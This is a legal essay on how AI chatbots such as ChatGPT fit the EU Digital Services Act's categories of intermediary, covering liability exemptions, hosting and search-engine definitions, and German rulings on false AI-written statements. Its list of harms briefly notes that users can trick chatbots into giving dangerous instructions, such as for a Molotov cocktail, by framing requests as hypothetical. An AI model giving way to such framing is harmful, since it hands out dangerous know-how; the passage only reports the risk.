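# Where AI chatbots fit in the EU Digital Services Act's categories of intermediary

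## The EU's rules for online intermediaries and the question Botero Arcila asked

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the European Union's general law on online intermediaries. These are companies that carry or store information supplied by other people, such as web hosts, social networks and marketplaces. The DSA protects them from some liability for their users' material and gives them duties that grow with their role and size. It covers companies from anywhere in the world that offer such services to people in the EU. Under Article 2, it applies only to intermediary services.

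A chatbot fits this scheme badly. When someone asks OpenAI's ChatGPT a question, a language model generates the answer. No outside author wrote it, so it is hard to say for whom OpenAI is acting as an intermediary. Timing explains part of the problem. According to European Sources Online, a reference database on EU affairs, the text was informally agreed in April 2022 and the DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022. ChatGPT appeared that same month. Pliauškaitė and Chaudhry point out in *AI and digital governance* that lawmakers did not draft the DSA with generative AI in mind.

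In *Is it a Platform?* (2023), the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila took up the mismatch between AI chatbots and the DSA's categories. Her full title names two possible categories for ChatGPT, platform and search engine. A service's category matters because it affects the "immunities and obligations" that the DSA provides (Keller and Barata, *Digital Services Act*).

### The exemptions from liability

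The immunities come almost word for word from an older law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000). National rules on intermediaries' liability had begun to diverge, and lawmakers thought this held back cross-border services. They chose to protect companies that handle information without shaping it. Bassini and Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), trace the immunities to intermediaries' lack of editorial control, which distinguishes them from publishers.

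The exemptions only protect providers from liability that arises under some other rule, such as a national defamation law. An exemption blocks a claim if the provider meets its conditions. A provider that fails them is not automatically liable, but has to defend itself under the ordinary law. The legal scholar Busch (2023) contrasts this system, in which a host's protection depends on what it knows, with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which gives platforms immunity regardless of what they know, except for a few kinds of claim.

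The DSA has three categories of intermediary service, each with its own conditions. All three refer to a "recipient of the service", meaning any person or business that uses it.

**Mere conduit.** A mere conduit transmits a recipient's information over a network, or gives access to a network. Virtual private networks and internet telephony are examples. Under Article 4 the provider is not liable for what passes through, on condition that it

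- does not initiate the transmission,
- does not select the receiver, and
- does not select or modify the information.

A conduit can automatically store data during transmission without losing its exemption if the storage serves only the transmission and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary for it. Lack of knowledge is not a condition of the exemption, so a conduit that learns of a customer's illegal traffic remains exempt unless it deliberately collaborates with that customer.

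**Caching.** A caching service also transmits recipients' information, but it keeps temporary copies, automatically and for the sole purpose of making onward transmission to other recipients more efficient. Content delivery networks, which hold copies of web pages close to the people reading them, are the standard case. Article 5 has five conditions. The provider must

- leave the information unmodified,
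- comply with the conditions on access to it (a paywall, for instance),
- follow the industry's recognised rules on updating it,
- not interfere with the lawful use of recognised technology for collecting data on how people use it, and
- remove or block its copy expeditiously once it actually knows that the original has gone from the network or become inaccessible, or that a court or authority has ordered this.

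A hosting service stores information provided by a recipient, at that recipient's request. This is the broadest category, ranging from cloud storage to social networks. Under Article 6, a host is exempt from liability while it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that acquires such knowledge or awareness stays exempt only if it acts expeditiously to remove the content or disable access to it. The exemption does not apply if the recipient acts under the host's authority or control. It also does not protect a marketplace from liability under consumer law if the marketplace leads an average consumer to believe that it is the seller or that the seller acts under its control.

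Suppose a user posts a review that falsely accuses a restaurant owner of fraud. While the review site doesn't know about it, the owner cannot recover damages from the site, regardless of national defamation law. The owner then sends a notice that identifies the review and explains what is wrong with it. If a diligent host could see from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the review is clearly illegal, the site now has actual knowledge. It loses its exemption from liability unless it takes the review down quickly. A general awareness that some reviews on the site must be illegal would not have given the site actual knowledge, and neither would its use of software to index and recommend reviews.

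Article 8 supports this arrangement by barring authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Without that ban, the knowledge condition would offer little protection, since a host required to read every post could hardly claim not to know what was in them. Courts can still order a provider to end or prevent a particular infringement, even when the exemption applies. Under Article 7, a provider does not lose its exemption just because it chooses to look for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith.

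The move from the 2000 Directive to the DSA changed the form of these rules more than their substance. A directive takes effect through each member state's own legislation, and the national versions had come to differ. A regulation such as the DSA applies directly. Article 89 of the DSA deletes Articles 12 to 15 of the Directive and treats references to them as references to Articles 4, 5, 6 and 8 of the DSA. The DSA's modest additions are the protection for voluntary searches, the exception for marketplaces, and security as a second permissible purpose of caching under Article 5.

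Lawmakers also left an older question about search engines unresolved. In 2000, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to examine whether it should propose rules on the liability of providers of hyperlinks and "location tool services", which include search engines. In the 2022 DSA, lawmakers defined an online search engine as a kind of intermediary service, but still did not specify whether it is a conduit, a cache or a host.

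For chatbots, the important phrase in the DSA's categories is information "provided by a recipient of the service". It recurs across the categories and is absent only for the bare provision of network access. Under Recital 18, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, the exemptions therefore do not cover information that comes from the provider itself. A user's prompt is plainly information from a recipient. The output is harder to classify because, as Bassini and Palumbo observe, the user provides only the prompt.

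### Duties that do not depend on liability

The DSA's due diligence obligations concern how a company runs its service, including how people can complain, what the company publishes about its moderation, and, for the largest services, how it assesses and reduces risks to society. Every intermediary has a basic set of obligations, and hosts have additional ones. Online platforms, which are hosts that also disseminate the information they store to the public at the recipient's request, have further obligations on top of those. Very large online platforms and very large online search engines have the most.

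Under Recital 41, these obligations are independent of liability, so the two must be assessed separately. A host could be exempt from liability for every item on its servers and still breach the DSA by offering no usable way to report illegal content. A company could also meet every obligation and still lose a defamation case over something it wrote itself.

A service's category still affects both results. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of what the law means for online advertising, says that a search engine's classification determines whether it can use one of the exemptions, and that a search engine classed as a host also takes on hosts' additional duties. A company therefore cannot claim the protection for hosts without accepting the obligations. If a company offers several services, the DSA's rules apply only to those within their scope. Under recital 29, whether a service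 is a conduit, cache or host depends solely on its technical functions, assessed case by case.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a program with billions of numerical parameters. In training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. When a user enters a prompt, the model computes which fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. It does not open any documents during this process. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) note that nobody can attribute what the model has learned to specific sources. In a chatbot with web search, if the model determines that the prompt calls for a search, the system sends a query to a search provider and adds text from the resulting pages to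 the model's input. The model then generates its answer from the prompt, the retrieved text and its own parameters, usually with links to the pages. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searches for 46 percent of its queries.

The model composes the wording with or without search. Search gives it fresher material and gives the reader something to check, but the summary can still misstate the page it links to. Without search, there may be no page to check. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that one of the paper's authors, the legal scholar Mark Lemley, had been accused of misappropriating trade secrets and found liable. Version 4 did not repeat the claim. The paper attributes the error to the way models imitate their training text, generally without copying it, rather than to bad source material. An imitation of a news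 report about a lawsuit can be fluent and untrue.

With the restaurant review, somebody had to write the accusation before the site could store it, and the owner could sue that person whatever happened to the claim against the site. With Lemley, he or somebody else had only asked a question, and the only other party involved was OpenAI.

### Botero Arcila's starting point

Botero Arcila, who teaches at the law school of Sciences Po in Paris, published her essay in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, volume 3, issue 2. The abstract is dated 12 August 2023, when chatbots were only beginning to get web access. Microsoft had announced that it would build OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing, and Project DISCO, an industry association's blog, described a preview with a waiting list. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT's own search feature until October 2024. The typical chatbot answer in mid-2023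 therefore came from the model's parameters alone, which makes it harder to call the product a search engine.

Botero Arcila begins her essay with a list of harms. Language models invent information and present it as fact. Users can trick them into giving dangerous instructions, such as how to build a Molotov cocktail, by presenting the request as hypothetical. The models produce detailed arguments quickly, which may make disinformation very cheap to produce, although she acknowledges the counterargument that it already was. Their imitation of personal conversation can persuade people, which helps fraudsters. They also reproduce social biases from their training data. She also mentions a leak of ChatGPT users' data in March 2023 and the temporary ban by Italy's data protection authority. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million active users in January 2023, so any of these harms could spread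 widely.

Botero Arcila argues that language models, like other AI systems, can entrench discrimination and corporate surveillance while remaining opaque, and that, like social media, they affect the quality of public debate. She also lists expected benefits, including time saved for professionals and easier access to services for patients and students. She asks how to regulate the models to reduce some of the risks while still letting people have the benefits, and she concentrates on liability in the EU for speech and informational harms.

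In *Is it a Platform?*, a short notice of the essay, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center highlighted her thesis that many of the risks threaten the information ecosystem, and so Europe "can and should" tackle them, "at the outset", with "current content moderation law". The claim covers many of the risks, not all of them, and "at the outset" leaves room for other law later. "Current" was also slightly premature, because the DSA was in force in August 2023 but started to apply to intermediaries in general only on 17 February 2024.

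The harms Botero Arcila describes also fall under different rules. The DSA's liability exemptions concern illegal content, and a false accusation against a named person is often illegal. Most invented facts break no law. Lawful disinformation gives nobody a claim for damages, and if the DSA covers it at all, it does so through the largest services' duties to assess and reduce risks. Data protection law governs data leaks, and the DSA does not change that law.

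The weak point of the thesis is that it infers which law should apply from the kind of harm. Chatbots may well damage public debate as social media do, but the DSA's scope depends on what a service does with information, whatever harm results. A newspaper can mislead as many people as a social network can, yet its own articles are outside the DSA. So the "should" in Botero Arcila's sentence is easier to defend than the "can", which requires a category that a chatbot fits. More than two years after her essay, *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) still described it as unclear how models that people use for search would fit the DSA's liability framework, and noted that courts had needed over a decade to settle the liability of search engines. Bassini and Palumbo report that Botero Arcila thought the definition of an online search engine could already cover some language models. But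 in a passage that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, she conceded that search engines themselves "don't fit squarely in the definition of any of the intermediaries".

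## Testing a chatbot against each legal definition

Article 3(g) of the DSA defines an intermediary service as "one of the following": a mere conduit, a caching service or a hosting service. This list is closed, and the DSA's other categories fall within it, since an online platform is a type of hosting service and an online search engine is a type of intermediary service. A chatbot that fits none of the three listed categories therefore can't be a platform or a search engine, even if it closely resembles one.

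Recital 29 allows one product to contain several intermediary services, so it helps to test each kind of information separately. ChatGPT handles users' prompts, the instructions and files that some users upload to build their own versions of it, the web pages it retrieves, and its output. These come from different people, and the definitions depend on who provided the information.

### Mere conduit and caching

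ChatGPT is not a mere conduit, because it neither passes a user's information on nor provides network access. A prompt goes no further than OpenAI, which sends back text that the user didn't provide.

Caching looks like a slightly better fit, because ChatGPT briefly holds text from other people's pages when it searches the web. But it holds the text so that the model can write something else from it, not just to pass it on more efficiently. Under Recital 21, a caching service must also preserve the integrity of the information to qualify for the liability exemption, and a summary does not do this.

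While lawmakers were negotiating the DSA, there was serious support for treating ordinary search engines as caches. The Czech search company Seznam (2021) argued in an open letter that search engines store information only temporarily and have less power over it than hosts do, since a page stays online after a search engine removes the link. National governments took a similar view in the Council of the EU's negotiating text, *Proposal for a Regulation on a Single Market For Digital Services* (2021), which listed search engines beside conduits, caches and hosts and extended the caching exemption to search results. Buri and van Hoboken (2021), in *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act*, thought this choice raised fewer problems for free expression than the hosting rules would. A host can lose its exemption by ignoring a complaint, so it has more reason than a cache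 to remove anything doubtful.

Rightsholders objected to the amendment. IFPI (2022), which represents the recording industry, called it technically incorrect because search engines are not caches, and wanted decisions to remain case by case. In March 2022, the French Presidency of the Council offered a narrower version in its *Piste de compromis sur les dispositions relatives aux moteurs de recherche* (2022), which protected only elements "strictly limited to locating the information" that the user had asked for. Lawmakers left both versions out of the final DSA.

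The failed proposal would have done little for a chatbot anyway. It kept the condition that the provider must not modify the information, and the French draft covered only locating it. Unlike a list of links, a paragraph that combines five pages does much more than locate information.

### Hosting

Botero Arcila thought hosting was the most likely category for search engines. In passages that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, she argued that search engines "could fit into the broader definition of a hosting service" that the EU Court of Justice adopted in a case about Google. ChatGPT stores queries and user information on its servers, and she compared this with Google AdWords, which the Court had been willing to treat as a host.

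AdWords was Google's system for selling adverts beside search results. An advertiser wrote the advert and chose the search terms that triggered it, and Google stored both at the advertiser's request. That fits the definition of hosting, and Recital 29 now gives "paid referencing services" as an example.

The analogy is imperfect because Google showed the public the same adverts it had stored for advertisers, whereas ChatGPT stores the user's question and the harm usually comes from the answer. If one of Google's adverts infringed a trade mark, the hosting rules applied to the advert itself. The analogy also covers only part of Google's business. The French Presidency wrote in its draft that a search engine may be a host for the adverts it stores at advertisers' request, but that ordinary search results needed a rule of their own.

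Six months before Botero Arcila's essay, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) concluded that the DSA did not apply to large generative models at all, and called this a dangerous loophole. Lorente and Gardhouse quote the reason from the published version: users request information through prompts, but they "can hardly be said to provide this information", because the model produces the text. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted much the same outcome as Botero Arcila, including procedures for reporting illegal output, but thought lawmakers would have to extend the DSA to get it.

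Their objection seems right about the output, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept it. Saving the output in a chat history doesn't change this, because the user may have asked for the storage but still didn't provide the text. A user who pastes an old answer into a new prompt does provide it, but only as part of that prompt. Lorente and Gardhouse rely instead on two things that users clearly provide.

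One kind of information a chatbot might host is the user's prompt. Hosting requires that the user request storage, and few people open ChatGPT in order to store their questions. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that users request it implicitly, because they return to old conversations, continue them across sessions and share them, none of which would work if OpenAI discarded the prompts. They also argue that an indirect request may be enough, because Recital 14 requires a "direct request" before information counts as disseminated to the public, while the definition of hosting does not include the word "direct".

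This works reasonably well for saved chat history, but less well for prompts that OpenAI keeps for its own purposes. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, OpenAI's terms allow it to use prompts to develop new services unless the user opts out, and it keeps even temporary chats for 30 days. It's hard to see how a user who chooses a temporary chat is requesting storage.

The argument also applies broadly. If an implied request for storage is enough, an online shop hosts the delivery instructions its customers type in, and a tax calculator that saves users' figures for next year hosts those figures. That may be tolerable, since they would be hosts for nothing else, but it shows that little follows from calling ChatGPT a host of prompts. A critic could add that storage that is merely integral to a conversation is part of the text-generating service, not a separate hosting service.

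Custom GPTs are a much easier case. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by writing instructions and uploading documents. The builder deliberately stores this material with OpenAI and expects it to stay there until the builder deletes it, much as with cloud storage. If someone uploads a pirated textbook to a custom GPT, OpenAI is hosting the textbook. The answers the custom GPT gives other people are still output, even though the builder's instructions shaped them.

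### Online platform

A host becomes an online platform when it disseminates stored information to the public. Under Recital 14, this means making the information easily accessible to users in general, potentially an unlimited number of them, without further action by the person who provided it. Information can count as disseminated to the public even if users have to register, as long as the service admits them automatically, and regardless of how many people actually look at it.

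An ordinary chat fails this test because only the user can see it. Shared links come closer to meeting it, since ChatGPT lets a user create a link to a conversation that anyone with the address can open without approval from OpenAI or the user. Lorente and Gardhouse think this still fails because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where strangers could come across the conversation. That seems the better reading as long as the user has to send the link to each reader. It is less convincing once somebody posts the link on a popular forum, although the forum then does most of the disseminating. Lorente and Gardhouse also point out that Meta has started to show users' chatbot conversations publicly, which arguably makes its chatbot a platform already.

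Public custom GPTs come closest to being online platforms. Any registered user can search for them in a directory within ChatGPT, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that they meet the definition. OpenAI might be able to rely on an exclusion in Article 3(i). It covers dissemination that is only a minor feature of another service, if the feature cannot technically work without that service and the provider isn't using the arrangement to avoid the rules. Recital 13 gives the example of a newspaper's comments section. A custom GPT cannot run without ChatGPT's model, so whether the exclusion applies would probably depend on whether the directory is a minor feature. Lorente and Gardhouse note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs.

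Bassini and Palumbo doubt whether chatbots disseminate their output to the public at all. A social network shows one post to many people, whereas ChatGPT writes a new answer for each person who asks. A million users may therefore receive similar false statements without OpenAI having published any one of them to more than one person. Bassini and Palumbo also question whether a company can be an intermediary for content that its own system generated. Together, these points limit the platform category to what the builder of a custom GPT supplied, such as instructions and documents.

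The position changes when a user copies a chatbot's answer into a post on the social network X. The user has then provided the answer to X, which hosts and disseminates it like any other post. Bassini and Palumbo describe a resulting gap, in which the Commission may be able to act against X as a platform but not necessarily against Grok, the chatbot built into X.

### Online search engine

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that

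- lets users enter queries on any subject, as a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input,
- does so in order to search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in a particular language, and
- returns results in any format in which users can find information related to what they asked for.

A prompt is plainly either a phrase or an "other input" under Article 3(j). The definition doesn't require results to be a list of links. Botero Arcila based her case for including some language models on its words "in any format". As Bassini and Palumbo summarise her argument, the definition applies regardless of how a search engine presents its results. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, develops the same point for ChatGPT with web search, describing the chatbot as a shortcut that scans relevant websites for the user and writes up what it finds.

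This is persuasive up to a point, but the freedom of format applies to "results", so there must have been a search. With web search switched on, ChatGPT does search, drawing on outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's use of outside providers shouldn't matter, since Article 3(j) doesn't require the provider to run its own index. Gaps in coverage don't disqualify ChatGPT either, because the definition only requires that searches cover "in principle" all websites. Some publishers block ChatGPT, but Lorente and Gardhouse observe that Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and nobody doubts that Google is a search engine.

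Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, supports this reading. It describes a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, incorporates the results into its existing knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information", and it treats this as a way of providing an online search engine. ChatGPT with web search fits that description fairly well. The recital can't change a definition in another law, but it is good evidence that lawmakers saw no conflict between synthesised answers and Article 3(j).

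Schaal and her co-authors have two further arguments, both weaker. They cite the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, in which it took a "functional approach" to the term "provider". But that decision concerned who was providing a service, and the question here is what kind of service a chatbot is. They also argue from the risks that chatbots pose and from ChatGPT's very large number of users. But size and risk determine how heavy a search engine's duties are, not whether a service is a search engine.

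#### Answers without a web search

Much of what ChatGPT does involves no web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall that their 2023 argument for calling it a search engine depended on a version with web access that was about to launch. They note that the ordinary chat interface does not necessarily search anything.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that a model answering from its parameters alone is, in effect, searching. After training on much of the internet, the model can respond to open-ended questions on almost any subject, as a search engine does from its index. They cite 2024 research by Hernandez and colleagues on how models recall facts. For many factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, a simple linear transformation of the model's internal representation of the first item approximates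 how the model retrieves the second. On this view, the parameters work somewhat like an index, and excluding a service because its index has an unusual structure would be too formalistic.

The research is decent evidence that models store facts in a retrievable form, but not that they search websites, as Article 3(j) requires. A model without web access can't find a page published after its training ended, and it can produce "information" that was never on any website. For example, ChatGPT could produce its false story about Mark Lemley from plenty of text about other people's lawsuits, even if no page contained the accusation.

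The remaining argument, that search engines and chatbots share the purpose of answering people's questions, would also apply to encyclopaedias and reference librarians. Recital 119 of the AI Act is again a problem for Lorente and Gardhouse, because it covers chatbots "to the extent that" they perform searches of, in principle, all websites, which suggests a distinction between answers that involve a search and answers that don't. Many prompts also aren't queries in any useful sense. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email isn't looking for anything on the web.

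The distinction is hard to apply in practice because answers with and without a web search appear in the same conversation, and the search is often triggered automatically. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission said it treated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 because the chatbot responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". That wording leaves open the status of answers produced without a search.

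### What kind of intermediary is a search engine?

To count as a search engine, a chatbot that meets the rest of the definition in Article 3(j) must also be an intermediary service. The closed list in Article 3(g) limits intermediary services to conduits, caches and hosts. Recital 28 mentions search engines among the services that can benefit from the liability exemptions, but only "to the extent that they qualify" as one of those three.

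On a strict reading, if search engines fit none of the three categories, nothing is an online search engine under the DSA, and the rules for very large ones apply to no service. A court would surely try to avoid that absurd result. The Commission has already designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing as very large online search engines, and Schaal et al. report that it identified both as intermediary services under Article 3(g).

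Lorente and Gardhouse solve the problem by classing all search engines as hosts. They argue that users implicitly ask for the storage, because their queries feed the search histories and profiles that make personalised results possible. They add that several provisions of the DSA deal with platforms and search engines together, and that lawmakers rejected a separate category for search engines, presumably because the existing categories were meant to be enough. Schaal and her co-authors make a similar argument for ChatGPT, based on the feedback it stores to tailor its answers.

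None of this is conclusive. Lawmakers can give two kinds of service the same duties without putting them in the same category. In Article 3 they defined a platform as a "hosting service" and, in the next point, a search engine as an "intermediary service", which is an odd choice of words if they thought both were hosts. Their rejection of the Council's text may mean only that they could not agree. The hosting theory also implies, strangely, that a search engine that deleted every query immediately would fall outside the DSA because it stored nothing for its users, even if it returned exactly the same results as Google.

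A chatbot might also qualify as a hosting service if website publishers count as recipients of its service. Under Article 3(b), a recipient can be someone who uses a service to make information accessible, and a publisher who invites ChatGPT's crawler in arguably does that. A search engine that stores the publisher's pages would then be storing a recipient's information. The argument is again weakest on the requirement that the recipient request the storage. Publishers can use tags to opt in or out, but most site owners have probably never thought about it, and failing to block a crawler is hardly a request for storage.

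The remaining option is to accept that search engines are in practice a fourth category, even though Article 3(g) lists only three. This would match how the Commission applies the DSA, and the classification would not depend on stored queries. But it would give search engines the separate status that lawmakers declined to write into the law. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, hosting is probably the safest classification for a chatbot with web search, though it is based on the storage of users' prompts and does not make OpenAI a host of the output.

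Lorente and Gardhouse's overall conclusion is that ChatGPT is a hybrid, a hosting service that is mainly a search engine but has elements of an online platform. That is a reasonable description of the product, provided nobody takes it to mean that both sets of rules cover everything ChatGPT does. For each kind of information, the likeliest answers are these:

| Information | Mere conduit or caching | Hosting | Online platform | Online search engine |
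|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No. They stop at the provider. | Probably, for saved chats. Doubtful for prompts kept only for the provider's own use. | No for private chats. Doubtful for shared links. | They serve as queries when the chatbot searches the web. |
| Custom GPTs (instructions and files) | No. Storage is lasting and deliberate. | Yes. | Probably, if public, unless the directory is only a minor feature. | No. They are not websites. |
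| Retrieved pages | No. The model uses them to write a new text. | Doubtful. Few publishers ask for storage. | No. | Yes. They are what the chatbot searches. |
| Output | No. The user did not provide it. | No, for the same reason. | No, unless a user posts it on a platform elsewhere. | Probably a "result" after a web search. Probably not without one. |

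## Who is liable for what the model writes

Because the DSA's liability exemptions cover only information that a recipient supplied, hosting a user's prompt does not by itself protect OpenAI against claims over the output. Suppose a user pastes a pirated novel into ChatGPT and saves the conversation. If the novelist sues over the stored copy, OpenAI can invoke the hosting exemption. Now suppose the user asks whether a local builder is honest, and ChatGPT generates a false statement that the builder was convicted of fraud. If the builder sues over that statement, the exemption does not apply, because the user supplied only the question.

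Some output is harder to separate from the prompt. If a user pastes in an angry letter and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling, the resulting text is almost entirely the user's own, and a court might reasonably treat it that way. The German cases so far have mostly involved answers to questions, where the false statement first appeared in the output.

### Neutrality

A host can also lose its exemption for information that a recipient did supply, if it gets too involved with that information. The EU Court of Justice developed this condition, called neutrality, in two trade mark cases under the 2000 Directive.

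In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton and other trade mark owners sued over AdWords adverts that appeared beside searches for their brands. The Court held that Google could be a host for the adverts if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew about nor controlled the data it stored. Google did not lose its neutrality by charging advertisers or by matching their keywords to users' searches. But the Court told the French courts to consider any part Google had played in drafting the adverts or choosing the keywords.

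*L'Oréal v eBay* (C-324/09, 2011) applied the test to a marketplace whose sellers were infringing L'Oréal's trade marks. eBay could store the sellers' offers, set the terms of its service and take a fee while remaining neutral. But under paragraph 116, an operator that optimises the presentation of particular offers, or promotes them, plays an active role and loses the exemption "in the case of those data". eBay could therefore lose its protection for a listing it had helped improve and keep it for the others. Recital 18 of the DSA preserves this test.

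Strictly speaking, the question of neutrality doesn't arise for a chatbot's output, because the user did not supply it. If a court generously accepted that users supply the output through their prompts, the provider would still have to be neutral. OpenAI's best argument would be that generation is automatic and no employee knows what a given answer contains. But control rules out neutrality even without knowledge, and a company that trains the model, writes its standing instructions and filters its answers has considerable control. Google could have lost its exemption for helping to draft a short advert, which is a smaller role than drafting a whole answer, as a chatbot does.

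### The Munich case

The most detailed German ruling on a false AI-written search summary is LG München I (2026), which a regional court in Munich issued on 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26. A publishing house with twelve imprints, together with one of its subsidiaries, brought the case over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

On 20 January 2026, a search for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the business as known for dubious practices. A second search on 26 January produced a similar text. The overviews linked the publishers to unrelated companies. They also contained claims that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names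 to be harder to identify. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

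The publishers asked for an interim injunction, not damages. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes an infringement, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated Google as an indirect interferer for its search results, so Google had to act on a linked page only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. Google wanted the same rule for its overviews, but the Munich court refused and gave three main grounds for treating the text as Google's own.

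- **Wording and structure.** Google had not simply displayed links and short previews. The overviews answered the question in their own words, under headings about the features of the alleged scam and what readers should do. None of the sources had this structure.
- **Claims found in no source.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the suspect companies or accused them of frequent name changes.
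- **The gap in protection.** The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages over statements that those owners had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for a falsehood that took some investigation to establish.

The missing sources are the strongest ground, and the court gave them particular weight. The point about wording is weaker on its own. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) objects that search engines have always used automated processes to organise information, so it isn't clear why putting the result into sentences should make it the provider's statement. An overview that accurately summarised a defamatory article would properly test the point about wording, though the person defamed could then also sue the article's author.

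Google argued that users could see the links and knew they should check AI-written text. The court compared the overviews to newspaper headlines, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the impression. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. It also rejected the comparison with ordinary search, because people need search engines to find anything on the internet but can manage without overviews. Google can also compare an overview with its sources, whereas a search company can't readily investigate other people's pages.

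The court dealt with the DSA only briefly. It held that the rules on hosts do not displace German law on reputation, because they only provide exemptions and because Article 6(4) in any case lets national courts order a provider to end an infringement. It then denied Google the hosting exemption, reasoning that Google was not acting only as a host. It did not consider whether the person searching had supplied the overview. The result is consistent with Recital 18, but the ruling is weak authority on the DSA. The hosting exemption would probably not have blocked the publishers' claim anyway, since they wanted only an injunction. Losing the more generous German rule for search engines mattered more to Google.

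The publishers lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a particular debt collection company. The court did not think this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. This appeared in neither overview, and the court would not prohibit something readers might only have inferred. Google had to pay 80 percent of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats a prohibited claim.

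The court classed the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. But it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody held it. This reasoning is a little uncomfortable, because it made Google responsible as the speaker without giving it a speaker's full protection. The reduced weight may not have changed the outcome, since the opinion depended on a false connection to other companies.

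#### The same facts with Google as a host

If Google had been a host of the overviews, the publishers' rights would have depended on what it knew and when. Google knew nothing about the accusations before 2 February, so the publishers could not have recovered damages for that period, however many customers had read them.

The complaint through the online form would have given Google actual knowledge only of the statements it showed to be clearly illegal. In the real case, Google argued that no violation was apparent because it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies, and the publishers had not explained why the remaining claims were false. The publishers would have had a good answer on the ties, because anyone who opened the cited article could see that it did not mention them. The claim that the publishers ignored customers' letters would have been much harder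 to assess, particularly as some online reviews did complain about their service. A court might well have found that Google knew about some illegal statements but not others.

Google would have had to act expeditiously on the statements it knew to be illegal. Similar accusations were still appearing eight days later, so it might have lost the exemption and had to defend itself under German law. It would have stayed exempt from damages for the other statements. The publishers could still have sought an injunction, but the German rule for indirect interferers would have required an obvious violation.

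A host can respond to a complaint about a restaurant review by deleting the review. But Google generates a new overview for every search, as LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, noted in a later case, so there is no single stored text to delete. To remove an accusation, Google would have to stop the system from making it again in different words.

### How other German courts have ruled

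Courts have reached these results under several branches of German law:

| Court and date | AI product | Legal basis | Result | Type of ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Google's AI Overviews | Competition law | Google won | Interim |
| LG Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok's account on X | An association's reputation | Grok's operator lost | Interim |
| OLG Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Chatbot on a clinic's website | Unfair competition | The clinic lost | Full judgment, not final |
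| LG München I, 28 May 2026 | Google's AI Overviews | Companies' reputation | Google mostly lost | Interim |
| LG Berlin II, 1 June 2026 | Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Trade marks and unfair competition | Google won | Interim |

In Frankfurt, a group of doctors sued Google over an AI overview of penis enlargement surgery. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the court found the text "ultimately not false" when read in full, but thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, that theory comes from antitrust law.

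The Hamburg case arose from a post by Grok, xAI's chatbot, on its own X account. Replying to a user, Grok listed organisations that supposedly depended on state money, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence that it had. LG Hamburg (2025) held that the account's operator had made the statements its own by presenting them on that account. The court didn't mention the DSA. X hosts many users' posts, but here the operator was responsible for its own account, so there was no independent user to hold responsible.

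The higher regional court in Hamm heard a case about a clinic whose website chatbot falsely described the two doctors who ran the clinic as medical specialists. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court held that it was a tool under the clinic's control, not a third party. After a complaint, the clinic had easily added an instruction and a filter to prevent the false answer. The case is not closely comparable to ChatGPT, because the clinic was using the chatbot to advertise its own services.

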